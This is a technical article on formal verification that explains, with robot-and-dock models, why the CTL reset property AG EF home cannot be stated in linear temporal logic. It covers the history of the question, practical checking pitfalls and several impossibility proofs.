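# Why the reset property AG EF cannot be expressed in linear temporal logic

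## Background: systems, runs and the two temporal logics

The reset property requires a system that keeps running to be able to get back to a chosen home state from every state it can reach. A designer might ask that a chip never enter a configuration that no reset sequence can clear, or that a delivery robot never end up somewhere it cannot drive back from. The system only has to be able to return, so the robot may stay out forever as long as it can always drive back.

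To check such requirements automatically, engineers write them in a temporal logic, a formal language for facts that change as a system runs. A program called a model checker takes a description of the system and a formula, and determines whether the formula is true of that system. Two widely used temporal logics are linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas are true or false of a single run, and computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas are true or false of a state and can describe the different futures possible from that state. The reset property is AG EF home in CTL, and no LTL formula is equivalent to it.

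### States, steps and labels

A transition system, often called a Kripke structure, consists of a set of states, an initial state, the allowed steps between states, and labels for the basic facts that hold in each state. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, which proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs, used nearly the same object, consisting of states, a relation between each state and its possible successors, and an initial state. He pointed out that this definition assumes so little that it fits ordinary programs, programs that drive robots, and engineering and even biological systems, provided they change in discrete steps.

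The running example is a robot with a charging dock. The model has one label, "home", which applies only to the dock state. The robot starts at the dock in all three versions of the model.

| Model | Allowed steps |
|---|---|
| A | dock → hall, hall → dock, hall → hall |
| B | the steps of A, plus hall → cellar and cellar → cellar |
| C | dock → hall, hall → dock |

In model A, the robot can go out into the hall, wait there for any length of time, and come back. Model B has a cellar that the robot can enter but cannot leave. In model C, the robot cannot wait in the hall and must come back immediately.

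The stuck robot has the step cellar → cellar because, by convention, every state has at least one step out of it, so that every run can go on forever. Ben-Ari, Manna and Pnueli (1981) adopt this convention in *The Temporal Logic of Branching Time*, treating a finished program as one that repeats its last state forever. A trap state is a state from which no path leads to home. The cellar is the only one in the three models.

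A path is an infinite sequence of states that follows the allowed steps. Model C has exactly one path from the dock, which alternates between the dock and the hall forever. Model A has infinitely many, because each visit to the hall can last any number of steps, or forever. The trace of a path lists only the labels of its states, in order. The path that begins dock, hall, hall, dock has a trace that begins {home}, {}, {}, {home}, where {} stands for a state with no label. A trace shows only whether the robot is home at each step, so it doesn't distinguish the hall from the cellar, neither of which has a label.

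### Linear temporal logic

LTL formulas start from labels such as home and combine them with "not" (¬), "and", "or" and four temporal operators. We write π for a path and π[i] for the state at position i, counting from 0. The label home is true at position i when π[i] carries it. The operators work as follows.

- X φ ("next φ") is true at position i when φ is true at position i + 1.
- F φ ("eventually φ") is true at i when φ is true at some position j ≥ i.
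- G φ ("always φ") is true at i when φ is true at every position j ≥ i.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at i when ψ is true at some position j ≥ i, and φ is true at every position from i up to but not including j.

The present counts as part of the future, so F home is already true when the robot is at the dock. F φ is equivalent to "true U φ", and G φ to ¬F¬φ, so X and U are the only temporal operators we need. These clauses depend only on the labels of states, so the truth of an LTL formula on a path depends only on the trace.

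Under the usual rule, given in Gordon's lecture slides from Cambridge, a whole system satisfies a formula when the formula is true on all paths from the initial states. The formula leaves "on all paths" implicit, but TU Graz (2024) makes it explicit in its course slides by writing every LTL formula as A g, where A stands for "on all paths" and g contains no further mention of paths. Each formula therefore has one "for all paths", at the very front.

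A system may satisfy neither a formula nor its negation, because each is a claim about all paths. For example, X X home means that the robot is home two steps from now. Model C satisfies it, since its only path goes dock, hall, dock. Model A does not satisfy X X home, because the robot may still be waiting in the hall, and it does not satisfy ¬X X home, because the robot may have gone straight back.

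More important for the reset property, once the silent quantifier has fixed a path, the rest of the formula refers only to that path. Armoni, Bustan and colleagues, in *Resets vs. Aborts in Linear Temporal Logic*, describe linear languages as treating time "as if each moment in time has a unique possible future". In G F home, which requires the robot to be home infinitely often, both G and F range over positions of the same run. LTL has no operator for leaving that run at some state and checking whether another run from that state gets home. The "for all paths" in front of an LTL formula cannot be changed to "for some path" partway through.

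### Computation tree logic

*Computation Tree Logic* (Clouston, 2025) introduces CTL through an ambiguity in "next". In a system with branches, X φ might mean that every possible next state satisfies φ, or that at least one does. CTL removes the ambiguity by requiring each temporal operator to be paired with a path quantifier, either A ("on all paths from here") or E ("on some path from here"). A quantifier also cannot appear without an operator. The four operators and two quantifiers form eight pairs, six of which appear below with their values when the robot is in the hall.

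| Formula | True at a state when | Hall in A | Hall in B | Hall in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX home | some next state is home | yes | yes | yes |
| AX home | every next state is home | no | no | yes |
| EF home | some path reaches home | yes | yes | yes |
| AF home | every path reaches home | no | no | yes |
| EG ¬home | some path never meets home | yes | yes | no |
| AG ¬home | no path ever meets home | no | no | no |

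The remaining pairs are E[φ U ψ] and A[φ U ψ], which require "φ until ψ" on some path and on all paths, respectively. The columns for A and B are identical, so none of these pairs, evaluated on its own in the hall, shows that model B has a cellar. Showing that requires nesting one pair inside another.

*Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, a set of textbook pages reproduced by Farzan (2020), divides formulas into state formulas and path formulas. A path formula is a single temporal operator applied to state formulas. Putting A or E in front of it gives a state formula, which can be nested inside another temporal operator. So EX AF home is legal CTL, while EX F home is not, because the F has no quantifier of its own. Whether a state formula is true depends only on the current state, not on how the run got there, and every inner E or A ranges over all the paths that leave that state.

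Negation swaps A with E and F with G. If no path reaches home, then every path avoids home forever, so ¬EF home is equivalent to AG ¬home. Likewise, AG φ is equivalent to ¬EF ¬φ.

LTL and CTL can each express properties that the other cannot. For example, TU Graz notes that no CTL formula is equivalent to the LTL formula F G p, "from some point on, p holds for good". Clouston gives a system in which the obvious translation, AF AG p, fails. It has three states in a row, and the label p holds in the first and last but not in the middle one. The system can wait in the first state, and it stays in the last forever. Every path satisfies F G p, because the system either waits in the first state forever or passes through to the last. AF AG p is false, however, because a system that is waiting in the first state can still step into the middle one at any moment.

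### Reading AG EF home

Take the formula one operator at a time, starting from the initial state. A: on every path from here. G: at every position along it. E: there is some path from that position. F: with some position along it. And at that position, home. With the quantifiers written out, and Paths(s) for the set of paths that start in state s, the reset property of the robot is

∀π ∈ Paths(dock) ∀i ≥ 0 ∃ρ ∈ Paths(π[i]) ∃j ≥ 0 : ρ[j] carries the label home.

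Everything turns on ρ. It starts at a state on π, and from there it may go wherever the steps of the system allow. Compare the LTL formula G F home, written out the same way:

∀π ∈ Paths(dock) ∀i ≥ 0 ∃j ≥ i : π[j] carries the label home.

There is no ρ in this one, and the return has to happen on π itself.

Since every state has a step out of it, every reachable state lies on some infinite path, so AG means "for every reachable state". Laroussinie (2025), in *Emergency kit for CTL*, reads AG EF p as saying that from any reachable state, one can reach a state satisfying p. Hassan, Bradley and Somenzi, in *Incremental, Inductive CTL Model Checking*, rewrite the formula as ¬EF¬EF p. For the robot, this means that it cannot reach any state from which home is unreachable. It is often easiest to think of this as the system having no reachable trap state.

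Model A has two reachable states, and EF home is true in both. At the dock it is true with j = 0, because the robot is already there. In the hall it is true because of the step hall → dock. So AG EF home is true of model A. The path on which the robot waits in the hall forever doesn't make it false, because the robot could still go back at every moment of the wait. Tripakis (2019), in *Temporal logic, CTL*, makes the general point with a similar requirement, "it is possible to recover from any fault". A system can meet this requirement and still have a run that never recovers, so a single run cannot show whether the system meets it.

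In model B, the path dock, hall, cellar, cellar, and so on reaches the cellar at position 2. The only path from there stays in the cellar forever, where home is never true, so EF home is false in the cellar. AG EF home is therefore false of the model, even though EF home is true at the dock and in the hall, because AG requires EF home to be true at every state the robot can reach. If the cellar remained in the model but the robot could not reach it, AG EF home would be true. Model C satisfies AG EF home for the same reasons as model A.

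### Where the names come from

People have arrived at this property in different ways and given it different names. The name "reset" comes from hardware. Hassan and colleagues call AG EF p "resetability" and give it as an example of a property that needs branching-time semantics. The reset and abort operators in the hardware property languages ForSpec and Sugar 2.0 have a different meaning. As Armoni and colleagues describe them, they end the check of a formula early and count it as passed when a given signal arrives.

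The term "home" comes from the study of Petri nets, models in which tokens move between places and a state, called a marking, is a count of the tokens in each place. Best and Esparza, in *Existence of home states in Petri nets is decidable*, define a home state as a marking that is reachable from every reachable marking. Their examples, which are close to the engineer's, are a device that returns to its home state after a period of inactivity or when somebody pushes a reset button, and a self-stabilising system that recovers from failures without outside help. They add that such states are called "essential" in the theory of Markov chains. Desel and Esparza (1995), in *Free Choice Petri Nets*, use the term "home marking" for a home state.

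Their definition also covers sets. A set of markings is a home space when, from every reachable marking, at least one member of the set is reachable. This matches AG EF home when several states carry the label home. Suppose a robot leaves a yard through one of two one-way gates, each leading to a depot that it can never leave. If both depots are labelled home, the reset property is true, although the robot cannot get from one depot to the other and neither depot is a home state by itself. The set of all reachable markings is always a home space, so the property cannot fail if a designer labels every state home.

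For a system with finitely many states, Best and Esparza call it trivially decidable whether a given state is a home state and whether any home state exists. These questions are much harder for Petri nets, which can have infinitely many markings. They prove that an algorithm can decide whether a net has a home state, but also that this problem is at least as hard as deciding whether the net can reach a given marking.

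### From linear to branching time

Pnueli's 1977 paper sorted most of the properties people wanted to prove about programs into two kinds. An invariance is a property that holds throughout every execution, such as the absence of deadlock. An eventuality is a guarantee that one situation will always lead to another, for example that an operating system will answer each request. Both are claims about all executions, and a linear logic is enough to express them. Soon afterwards, in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, Lamport examined the logical foundations of Pnueli's approach and the relation between concurrency and nondeterminism.

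In 1981, Ben-Ari and colleagues described the choice between linear and branching time as a controversy. They thought the choice should depend on the programs and properties one wants to study, and that philosophy could not settle it. They listed several properties that call for branching time, including the case where there is "always one possible computation which realizes some goal". This is the reset property, though they did not call it that. Their logic, UB, had the six pairs in the table above. *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (Clarke and Emerson, 1982) introduced CTL, and Queille and Sifakis used a slightly different form of it for model checking. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla) then gave a checking procedure whose running time grows only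 linearly with the size of the formula and with the size of the state graph.

*Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time* (Emerson and Halpern, 1985) explains that CTL extends UB with the until operator. The reset property does not need this operator. The paper ranks a family of branching logics by what they can express, and the weakest keeps only EX and EF, with AX and AG available through negation. Even that logic can state the reset property, since AG EF home is equivalent to ¬EF¬EF home.

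## Deciding which return requirement is meant

A requirements document is more likely to contain the sentence "the system must always be able to return home" than the formula AG EF home. The sentence has at least four reasonable readings, partly because people use the same words for what does happen and what could happen. Lamport noticed this in the late 1970s at a seminar on Pnueli's logic. He recalls that in that logic, something is not always true exactly when it is eventually false, so "it doesn't always rain" means that the rain eventually stops. But to most computer scientists, a program that doesn't always give the right answer is one that might give a wrong one.

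Writing requirements in LTL is error-prone in general. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied researchers' and learners' understanding of LTL in four rounds over about two years and found that translating English into LTL was the most common source of errors.

### Four readings of the sentence

- **Home is reachable from the start (EF home).** At least one run gets home at least once.
- **Home is always still reachable (AG EF home).** This is the reset property.
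- **The system visits home again and again (GF home).** This is the recurrence property. Every run has to be home infinitely often.
- **The system can get home whatever the environment does.** Some steps are the system's to choose and others are the environment's. The system needs a way of choosing its own steps that leads home against every choice the environment could make.

EF home is trivially true for the robot because it starts at the dock. A more useful version is EX EF home, which requires that the robot can take a first step and still get home afterwards. All three models satisfy it. In model B, the robot can go out into the hall and come back, and the formula requires only one such run, so the cellar doesn't affect the result.

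The first three readings are ordered from weakest to strongest. If every run keeps returning home, then home is reachable from every state the robot can get into, which in turn means the robot can get home after its first step. Neither implication holds in reverse. Model B has a return trip but also a trap state, and model A, like a two-state example from TU Graz, has the reset property but allows a run that idles forever.

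The fourth reading depends on who picks each step, which the models leave out. If the robot picks every step, it can get home from any state that has a path home, and requiring this of every reachable state gives AG EF home. If the environment picks every step, the robot is sure to get home only if every path leads there, and requiring this of every reachable state gives AG AF home, which is equivalent to the recurrence property. In most real systems, the robot and the environment each pick some of the steps. In model A, whether the robot can ensure its return depends on who picks the step hall → hall. If the robot is waiting by choice, it can go home at any time. If somebody is holding the door to the dock shut, the robot may never get home, yet AG EF home is still true because that person could open the door.

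It also matters whether the requirement covers the design or only a plan for using it. In model B, a robot that picks its own steps can avoid the cellar, so it has a plan that always brings it home even though the design contains a trap. In *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, Nau calls a plan a weak solution if at least one of its execution paths reaches the goal and a strong solution if every path does. A strong-cyclic solution lies between the two. It satisfies the reset property on the runs of that one plan, so the goal is still reachable from every state the plan can lead to.

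Software that automatically builds a controller from a specification may start from the recurrence property instead. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on robot supervisors, uses GF g as its base condition for a goal g, together with an assumption about what the environment will eventually do. The paper notes that this condition is not enough when the robot's actions can fail. Earlier work on the same kind of robot software assumed that every action the robot starts will eventually report success or failure. Without such an assumption, an environment that never responds could prevent any controller from meeting its specification.

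### Three LTL attempts on models A, B and C

An engineer who has only an LTL tool might first try GF home. This is equivalent to G(¬home → F home), "whenever the robot is away, it eventually gets home". The second formula looks weaker because it requires F home only when the robot is away, but F home is already true whenever the robot is home.

In the third attempt, an inverted query, the engineer asks the model checker to prove the opposite of what she hopes for and counts a counterexample as success. For the robot, the formula is X G ¬home, "from the next step on, the robot is never home". It needs the X because the robot starts at the dock, so G ¬home would fail immediately without showing a return. A run that violates X G ¬home has to include a return trip.

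| Check | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG EF home | true | false | true |
| GF home | false | false | true |
| G(¬home → F home) | false | false | true |
| X G ¬home, expecting a counterexample | return path found: pass | return path found: pass | return path found: pass |

GF home is false of model A because the robot may idle in the hall. It is also false of model B, correctly, but the model checker may well return the same idle run as its counterexample, and that run does not reveal the cellar. The inverted query errs in the other direction. It passes all three models because each contains the path dock, hall, dock, so it does not detect the cellar.

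Every LTL formula in the table has the same truth value in A and B, while the reset property is true in one and false in the other. No other LTL formula could distinguish them either, because the two models have exactly the same traces.

The inverted query is a standard trick among users of TLA+, a specification language based on linear time. In *Existential quantifiers over behaviors for temporal properties?*, Helwer (2024) asked TLA+ users how to say that at least one run reaches some state, and Stephan Merz pointed him to the trick. Hillel Wayne, a formal methods consultant, replied that it works for simple reachability but doesn't combine well with other operators. His example was requiring that a system can reach a shutdown state from every point in its state space, which is the reset property with "shutdown" in place of "home".

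LTL can express "all runs avoid home", so checking that formula and inverting the answer shows whether some run reaches home. This method fails for the reset property, which requires that from every reachable state some path leads to home. Its negation is that there is a reachable state from which every path avoids home, or EF AG ¬home in CTL. Negation reverses the order of "all" and "some" but keeps both, and an LTL formula has only the one "for all paths" at its front.

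The trick is clumsy even for simple reachability. Wang (2020), in *How Can I Specify a State Can Be Reachable in TLC?*, worried about using it in an automated pipeline with TLC, the TLA+ model checker. Merz confirmed that the pipeline has to treat "successful verification" as the failure and that TLC stops at the first error, so the reachability check probably needs its own run.

### False alarms and false passes

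GF home gives a false alarm on model A, and the engineer will be tempted to remove the error by forcing returns. Deleting the step hall → hall turns model A into model C, which passes, but the robot can then no longer wait in the hall, which the requirement did not forbid.

In slides on finding deadlocks, Arm (2020) says that linear-time checks that something eventually happens often fail because of deadlocks that the design may be able to escape. Such a design has a way out but might never take it. Engineers respond by adding fairness constraints, which are assumptions that certain events will eventually happen. Arm warns that these are difficult to write and that a wrong one can hide real bugs.

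Suppose the engineer assumes that the robot takes the step hall → dock infinitely often. This removes the idle run that caused the false alarm in model A, so GF home passes. But it also removes every run of model B that enters the cellar, so GF home passes there too, even though model B lacks the reset property. The assumption is at fault because it excludes entering the cellar, which the robot can do. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) requires a fairness assumption to be feasible, meaning that the system can continue any finite beginning of a run in a way that satisfies the assumption. Under that requirement, no fairness assumption can guarantee a goal that lacks the reset property, since the system can follow a finite path to a state from which the goal is unreachable.

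People sometimes defend fairness by arguing that if the robot has some fixed chance of going home at each step in the hall, it will eventually get home with probability 1. *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2019) objects that this argument relies on probabilities that the model leaves out. Model A includes the possibility of leaving the hall but not its probability, so it also covers the case where somebody is holding the door shut.

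Replacing "eventually" with a deadline is no easier. Semiconductor Engineering describes assertions that require an event within N clock cycles. The check fails on designs that are merely slow if N is too small, and the tool is very unlikely to produce an answer if N is in the hundreds or thousands.

False passes are worse, because people rarely investigate a check that succeeds. The inverted query gives a false pass on model B. Automatic translation may make false passes more common. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), large language models wrote the formulas, and 23 of the failed translations could hold on a system that violated the requirement.

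Some hardware tools now check for the two symptoms separately. Dempsey's *Second formal check aids deadlock hunting* (2020) reports that Arm and the tool vendor Mentor proposed adding CTL-based checks to the usual linear-time ones. In the vendor's version, described in the slides *how to use formal analysis to prevent deadlocks*, the engineer writes an ordinary linear-time assertion and the tool works out the CTL checks. The tool then reports a proof, an escapable deadlock or a real deadlock. For "the robot eventually gets home", these would be the results for models C, A and B respectively. The engineer responds to an escapable deadlock by adding constraints for the legitimate ways out, and to a real one by debugging the design.

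### Is the property worth stating at all?

Leslie Lamport, who designed TLA+, thinks that engineers should not state AG EF as a requirement. In *Proving Possibility Properties* (1998), he asks what anyone would learn from a proof that a user can press q on a keyboard and then see a q on the screen. We already know that users can press keys. The requirements that matter are that a q appears if somebody types it and that no q appears otherwise, and linear temporal logic can express both. Lamport writes that possibility properties "may tell us nothing about a system", but that they are a useful sanity check on the model, which is wrong if its user can't press q.

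In his note on the paper, he goes further and argues that people who want possibility properties usually want something else. They may say that it should be possible for a customer to withdraw money from a cash machine, when the real requirement is that a customer who presses the right buttons must get the money. Withdrawing money is possible even for somebody without an account, if a meteorite hits the machine.

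Applied to the robot, Lamport's advice would be to add a label "recall" for the moments when an operator calls the robot back, and to require G(recall → F home). This is an LTL formula, and for many systems it is what the customer meant by "able to return". But it can also be true of a model in which the robot gets stuck permanently, for example in a cellar that the operator's radio doesn't reach, because the robot never gets a recall signal there. To rule this out, the engineer also has to show that a recall always remains possible, AG EF recall. Together, the two properties imply AG EF home, because from any reachable state some path leads to a recall, and every recall leads home. The possibility check that Lamport recommends for the model is therefore itself a reset property, with "recall" in place of "home".

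Wayne is less dismissive of possibility properties than Lamport. In *Proving What's Possible* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Computer Things, he calls them generally less useful in specifications than safety ("something bad can't happen") and liveness ("something good will happen"). He mainly uses them for a sanity check much like Lamport's, because a proof that every worker in a "Retry" state eventually leaves it is worthless if no worker can ever enter it. But he also gives an example where possibility is itself the requirement, in which a man can't shut down his computer because the system preferences program keeps interrupting the shutdown.

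He also suspects that he overlooks such properties because neither of his main tools, Alloy and TLA+, supports them directly. That seems a good reason not to give much weight to how rarely they appear in his kind of work. Chip designers have tools that can check such properties, and names for both the property and its failure.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, treat the property as a task for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act by collecting rewards. In one of their examples, the agent should always be able to return to its start state. They point out that LTL can't express this because it describes only what actually occurs. They also prove that no single ordinary reward function captures such a task in every environment. They argue for such tasks mostly on grounds of robustness. An agent trained in a simulation may face real dangers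 that the simulation got wrong, so it is safer to keep the agent away from states close to danger than to keep it only out of danger itself. They think that work on preventing side effects, where an agent does harm that its reward function doesn't cover, can also be naturally described as tasks of this kind.

Much of this disagreement depends on who makes the choices. In Lamport's examples, the user chooses and the machine has to respond, so a statement about what "can" happen describes the user and doesn't test the machine. In Wayne's shutdown example, the user also chooses, but the machine fails by taking away one of the user's options. For Skalse and Abate, the agent chooses and its environment responds according to fixed probabilities, so the ability to return is the agent's own, and the agent's choices can destroy it.

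Lamport's meteorite example is a fair objection to reading too much into a pass. If the model of the cellar included a passer-by who might carry the robot out, AG EF home would be true, even though the robot could sit there for years. A failure is much harder to dismiss, because it means that in the model the robot can reach a state from which no choices by the robot, the operator or a passer-by can bring it home. An engineer who gets a pass should therefore look at the paths home and check who has to take each step. If only the robot or its operator has to act, AG EF home is probably the right requirement. If a step depends on somebody with no reason to help, the requirement should be that the robot can get home whatever that person does.

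## Proving that no LTL formula states it

A CTL formula and an LTL formula are equivalent when they are true in exactly the same transition systems. To prove that AG EF home has no LTL equivalent, it is enough to find two systems where the reset property is true in the first and false in the second, but every LTL formula true in the first is also true in the second. Such a pair can be built from model A, the robot with a dock and a hall, either by adding a cellar or by removing the robot's way back to the dock.

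### The cellar proof

Models A and B have exactly the same traces. In model A, the robot starts at the dock and has to go to the hall next. It stays there for one or more steps and then either goes back to the dock or never does. Writing h for {home} and e for {}, the traces of A are therefore of two kinds:

- h, then one or more e, then h, then one or more e, and so on forever, when the robot keeps returning;
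- any finite number of such rounds (possibly none), then h, then e forever, when it stops returning.

B has all the steps of A, so every path of A is a path of B, and every trace of A is a trace of B. Conversely, a path of B that never enters the cellar is a path of A. If a path of B enters the cellar at position k, the robot is in the hall at position k − 1 and in the cellar from position k on. Replacing "cellar" with "hall" at all of those positions gives a path of A, because A has the step hall → hall. The trace stays the same, because neither the hall nor the cellar has a label. So every trace of B is a trace of A.

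Let φ be any LTL formula. A system satisfies φ when φ is true of all its traces. Since A and B have the same traces, either both satisfy φ or neither does. But A satisfies AG EF home and B does not, so no LTL formula φ is equivalent to AG EF home.

Laroussinie gives the same argument with a different pair of systems. His first system can stay in an unlabelled state forever or move at any time to a state labelled p, where it remains. His second system adds another unlabelled state that it can enter but never leave.

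### The deletion proof

Deleting the step hall → dock from model A gives model D, whose only steps are dock → hall and hall → hall. Its one path is dock, hall, hall, and so on forever. This is also a path of A, on which the robot leaves the dock and never returns.

Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent to AG EF home.

1. AG EF home is true of A, so φ is true of A, which means that φ is true on every path of A.
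2. The only path of D is one of those paths, so φ is true of D.
3. By the supposed equivalence, AG EF home is then true of D.

But in model D no path leads from the hall to the dock, so AG EF home is false of D. This is a contradiction, so no such φ exists.

Gordon gives this proof for "can always reach a state satisfying P" in *Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* and credits the textbook by Huth and Ryan. Baier and Katoen also use it in their textbook. The proof relies on a principle, stated by Kfoury in *Model-Checking* (2018), that if all the traces of one system are also traces of another, then every LTL formula true of the second is true of the first. Kfoury leaves finding a CTL formula for which this fails as an exercise, and AG EF home is one answer. An engineer who refines a design by removing some of its behaviour therefore keeps every LTL guarantee but can lose the reset property.

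### Lamport's theorem, and Emerson and Halpern's correction

Lamport proved the first result of this kind in 1980. He gave one set of formulas, built with "always" and "eventually", both a linear-time and a branching-time interpretation. He proved that the branching-time assertion "not never P", which is EF P in CTL, has no linear-time equivalent. He counted an assertion as valid in a model only if it was true at every state, so "not never P" was valid exactly when P was reachable from every state. This is the reset property for a system that can start in any of its states.

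His proof compares two models that differ by one execution. Let P be true in state p and false in state q. In the larger model, an execution that starts in q either stays there forever or moves to p at the first step and stays in p. Executions from any other state go straight to p. The smaller model lacks the execution that goes from q to p. Any linear-time assertion that is valid in the larger model is also valid in the smaller one, but "not never P" is valid only in the larger model.

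Emerson and Halpern, in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (1986), accepted the mathematics but objected to the models. In Lamport's larger model, the system can leave q at the first step, but it cannot wait one step in q and then leave. Its possible next steps therefore depend on how long it has been in q, although Lamport had said that a program's future should depend only on its current state. No transition system behaves like this, because a system with the steps q → q and q → p can stay in q for any length of time before it moves to p. Emerson and Halpern added the missing condition, fusion closure, which requires that when two executions pass through the same state, the system can also follow one up to that state and the other from there.

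They then proved the theorem again for ordinary transition systems. Their larger system has two states. P is false in the first, where the system can stay or move to the second, and true in the second, where the system must stay. The smaller system keeps only the first state. They state the theorem for EF P, but the same two systems, which Gordon also uses, prove it for AG EF P, since that formula is also true of the larger system and false of the smaller. They also proved that two state formulas are equivalent in Lamport's sense exactly when the formulas with AG in front are equivalent in the ordinary sense, provided the systems have fusion closure and every state starts some path. This makes precise the link between Lamport's "not never P" and AG EF P.

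The papers draw different conclusions about which logic to use. Lamport recommended branching time for nondeterministic algorithms, where the point is that some computation will succeed, and linear time for concurrent programs. He didn't regard the greater power of a combined logic as an advantage, since he thought an ideal logic would express the relevant properties of a model and none of the irrelevant ones. Emerson and Halpern agreed that linear time is generally adequate for verifying an existing concurrent program, but they gave an example of a specification for which it isn't. A process that serves a terminal should be able to wait forever for a character that nobody types, and it should also be able to receive a character and process it. The natural linear formula requires every run to do one or the other, so it is also true of a degenerate program in which the process can never keep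 waiting. The same problem arises in model D, where removing an option preserved every LTL formula that was true of A.

### How far each proof reaches

The cellar proof uses only the fact that an LTL formula's truth value for a system depends only on the system's set of traces, so it works for any other formalism of which this is true. Baier and Katoen, in the textbook pages that Farzan reproduces, state the general fact that two systems have the same traces exactly when they have the same linear-time properties. A linear-time property is any set of traces, and a system has the property when all its traces belong to the set.

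The cellar proof also covers the omega-regular properties, which are the sets of infinite traces that a finite automaton can recognise. Some cannot be expressed in LTL, such as "the robot is home at every even position, and may be anywhere at the odd ones", but the proof shows that such an automaton can't state the reset property either. *Automaton-Based Criteria for Membership in CTL* (Boker and Shaulian, 2018) cites a more general result by Grumberg and Kurshan. If a formula of CTL*, a logic that contains both LTL and CTL, is equivalent to requiring some omega-regular property of every trace, then LTL can express it.

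The cellar proof also applies to HyperLTL, a logic for comparing several traces of the same system. A HyperLTL formula begins with quantifiers over traces, such as "for every trace there is another trace", followed by an LTL formula about the labels on the chosen traces. Whether the formula holds still depends only on the system's set of traces, which is the same for A and B.

The deletion proof applies only to formulas that constrain each trace separately, so it does not cover HyperLTL. The HyperLTL formula "there is a trace on which the robot is home again after the first step" is true of A and false of D, so removing traces can make a HyperLTL formula false.

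| Formalism | Does the cellar proof apply? | Does the deletion proof apply? |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | yes | yes |
| Omega-regular automata | yes | yes |
| HyperLTL | yes | no |
| CTL, CTL*, modal mu-calculus | no | no |

The reset property is not equivalent to the obvious condition on the whole set of traces, that every finite beginning of a trace can continue in a way that gets home. This condition is false of D and true of A, as it should be, but it is also true of B, which lacks the reset property. A robot in B's cellar may have produced the beginning {home}, {}, {}, and that beginning can continue with a return because a robot waiting in the hall produces it too. From the set of traces we can tell that some robot with this history can get home, but not that every such robot can.

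### When labels identify every state

A and B have the same traces only because the hall and the cellar have the same label. If each state had its own label, the cellar would appear in the traces of B, and the LTL formula G ¬cellar would be true of A and false of B. In general, when every state has its own label, the set of traces determines which states and steps the system can reach. Two such systems with the same traces therefore agree on the reset property and on every CTL formula, so no version of the cellar proof can work for them.

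The deletion proof still works when the labels identify every state, as they do in models A and D, where the dock has the label home and the hall has no label. So even among such systems, no single LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF home. The obstacle in this case is the single "for all paths" at the front of an LTL formula.

If the states come from a known finite list and each has its own label, HyperLTL can state the reset property, unlike LTL, because it has both "every trace" and "some trace". The property holds exactly when, for every state s on the list, either no trace visits s or some trace visits s and is home then or later. An engineer with an LTL tool can reach the same answer by combining the results of several queries, but not with one formula.

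### Why the proofs do not apply to CTL

CTL formulas can distinguish A from B because their truth depends on which choices are open at each state, as well as on the traces. The notion of sameness that fits this is bisimulation. As Laroussinie defines it, a bisimulation is a way of pairing states of one system with states of another that meets these conditions:

- paired states have the same labels;
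- for every step from one of two paired states, the other has a step that leads to a paired state.

Two systems are bisimilar when some bisimulation pairs their initial states.

A bisimulation between A and B would have to pair their docks, because these are the initial states. Each dock has only one step, which leads to the hall, so the halls would have to be paired too. B's hall has a step to the cellar, which has no label, so A's hall must have a matching step to an unlabelled state. The only such step is hall → hall, so the cellar would have to be paired with A's hall. But A's hall also has a step to the dock, which is labelled home, while the cellar's only step leads back to the cellar. A and B are therefore not bisimilar, although they have the same traces.

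Baier and Katoen illustrate the difference with two drinks machines. After the customer pays, the first machine reaches a state from which it can deliver either soda or beer. The second machine nondeterministically blocks one of the two buttons at the moment of payment. In both machines, payments alternate with drinks and either drink can follow any payment, so the two machines have the same traces. In the state where the customer pays, the CTL formula AX(EX soda ∧ EX beer) is true of the first machine and false of the second.

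For systems in which every state has finitely many successors, Laroussinie proves a theorem that he credits to Hennessy: two states are bisimilar exactly when the same CTL formulas are true of them. One half goes by induction on formulas. The other half is a recipe for finding a formula that separates two states, and it works on the robot. B's hall has a step to the cellar that A's hall cannot match. For each successor of A's hall, pick a formula that is true there and false in the cellar. For the dock, "home" will do. For the hall, EX home will do. Now require a next state where both are false:

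EX(¬home ∧ ¬EX home).

This is true in B's hall, because of the cellar, and false in A's.

CTL* allows A or E in front of any combination of linear-time operators, so it can express both AG EF home and every LTL formula. It can also express properties that CTL cannot, but Browne, Clarke and Grümberg (1988) proved that if some CTL* formula is true of one finite system and false of another, then some CTL formula is also true of the first and false of the second.

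The modal mu-calculus, which defines sets of states by repeated calculation, also gives bisimilar states the same truth values. *From Linear Time to Branching Time* (2005), by Kupferman and Vardi, gives the reset property in this logic. In the notation used here, it is

νX. (μY. home ∨ EX Y) ∧ AX X.

The part that begins with μY describes the smallest set that contains the home states and every state with a step into the set. These are the states where EF home is true. The whole formula describes the largest set of these states that no step leaves, which is the set of states where AG EF home is true.

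A logic can separate any two systems that differ on a property and still be unable to state that property. Laroussinie's example is the property that some path visits p infinitely often. Whenever this is true of one system and false of another, some CTL formula separates them. But the formula depends on the pair, and no single CTL formula separates all such pairs.

### A test for any CTL formula

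Both proofs needed a well-chosen pair of models. *Expressibility results for linear-time and branching-time logics* (Clarke and Draghicescu, 1989) gives a test that takes less ingenuity: a CTL formula has an equivalent LTL formula if and only if deleting every A and E from it produces one.

Deleting the quantifiers from AG EF home leaves GF home, the recurrence property. In model A, where the robot may wait in the hall forever, AG EF home is true and GF home is false. This one model shows that the two formulas are not equivalent, so by the test AG EF home has no LTL equivalent.

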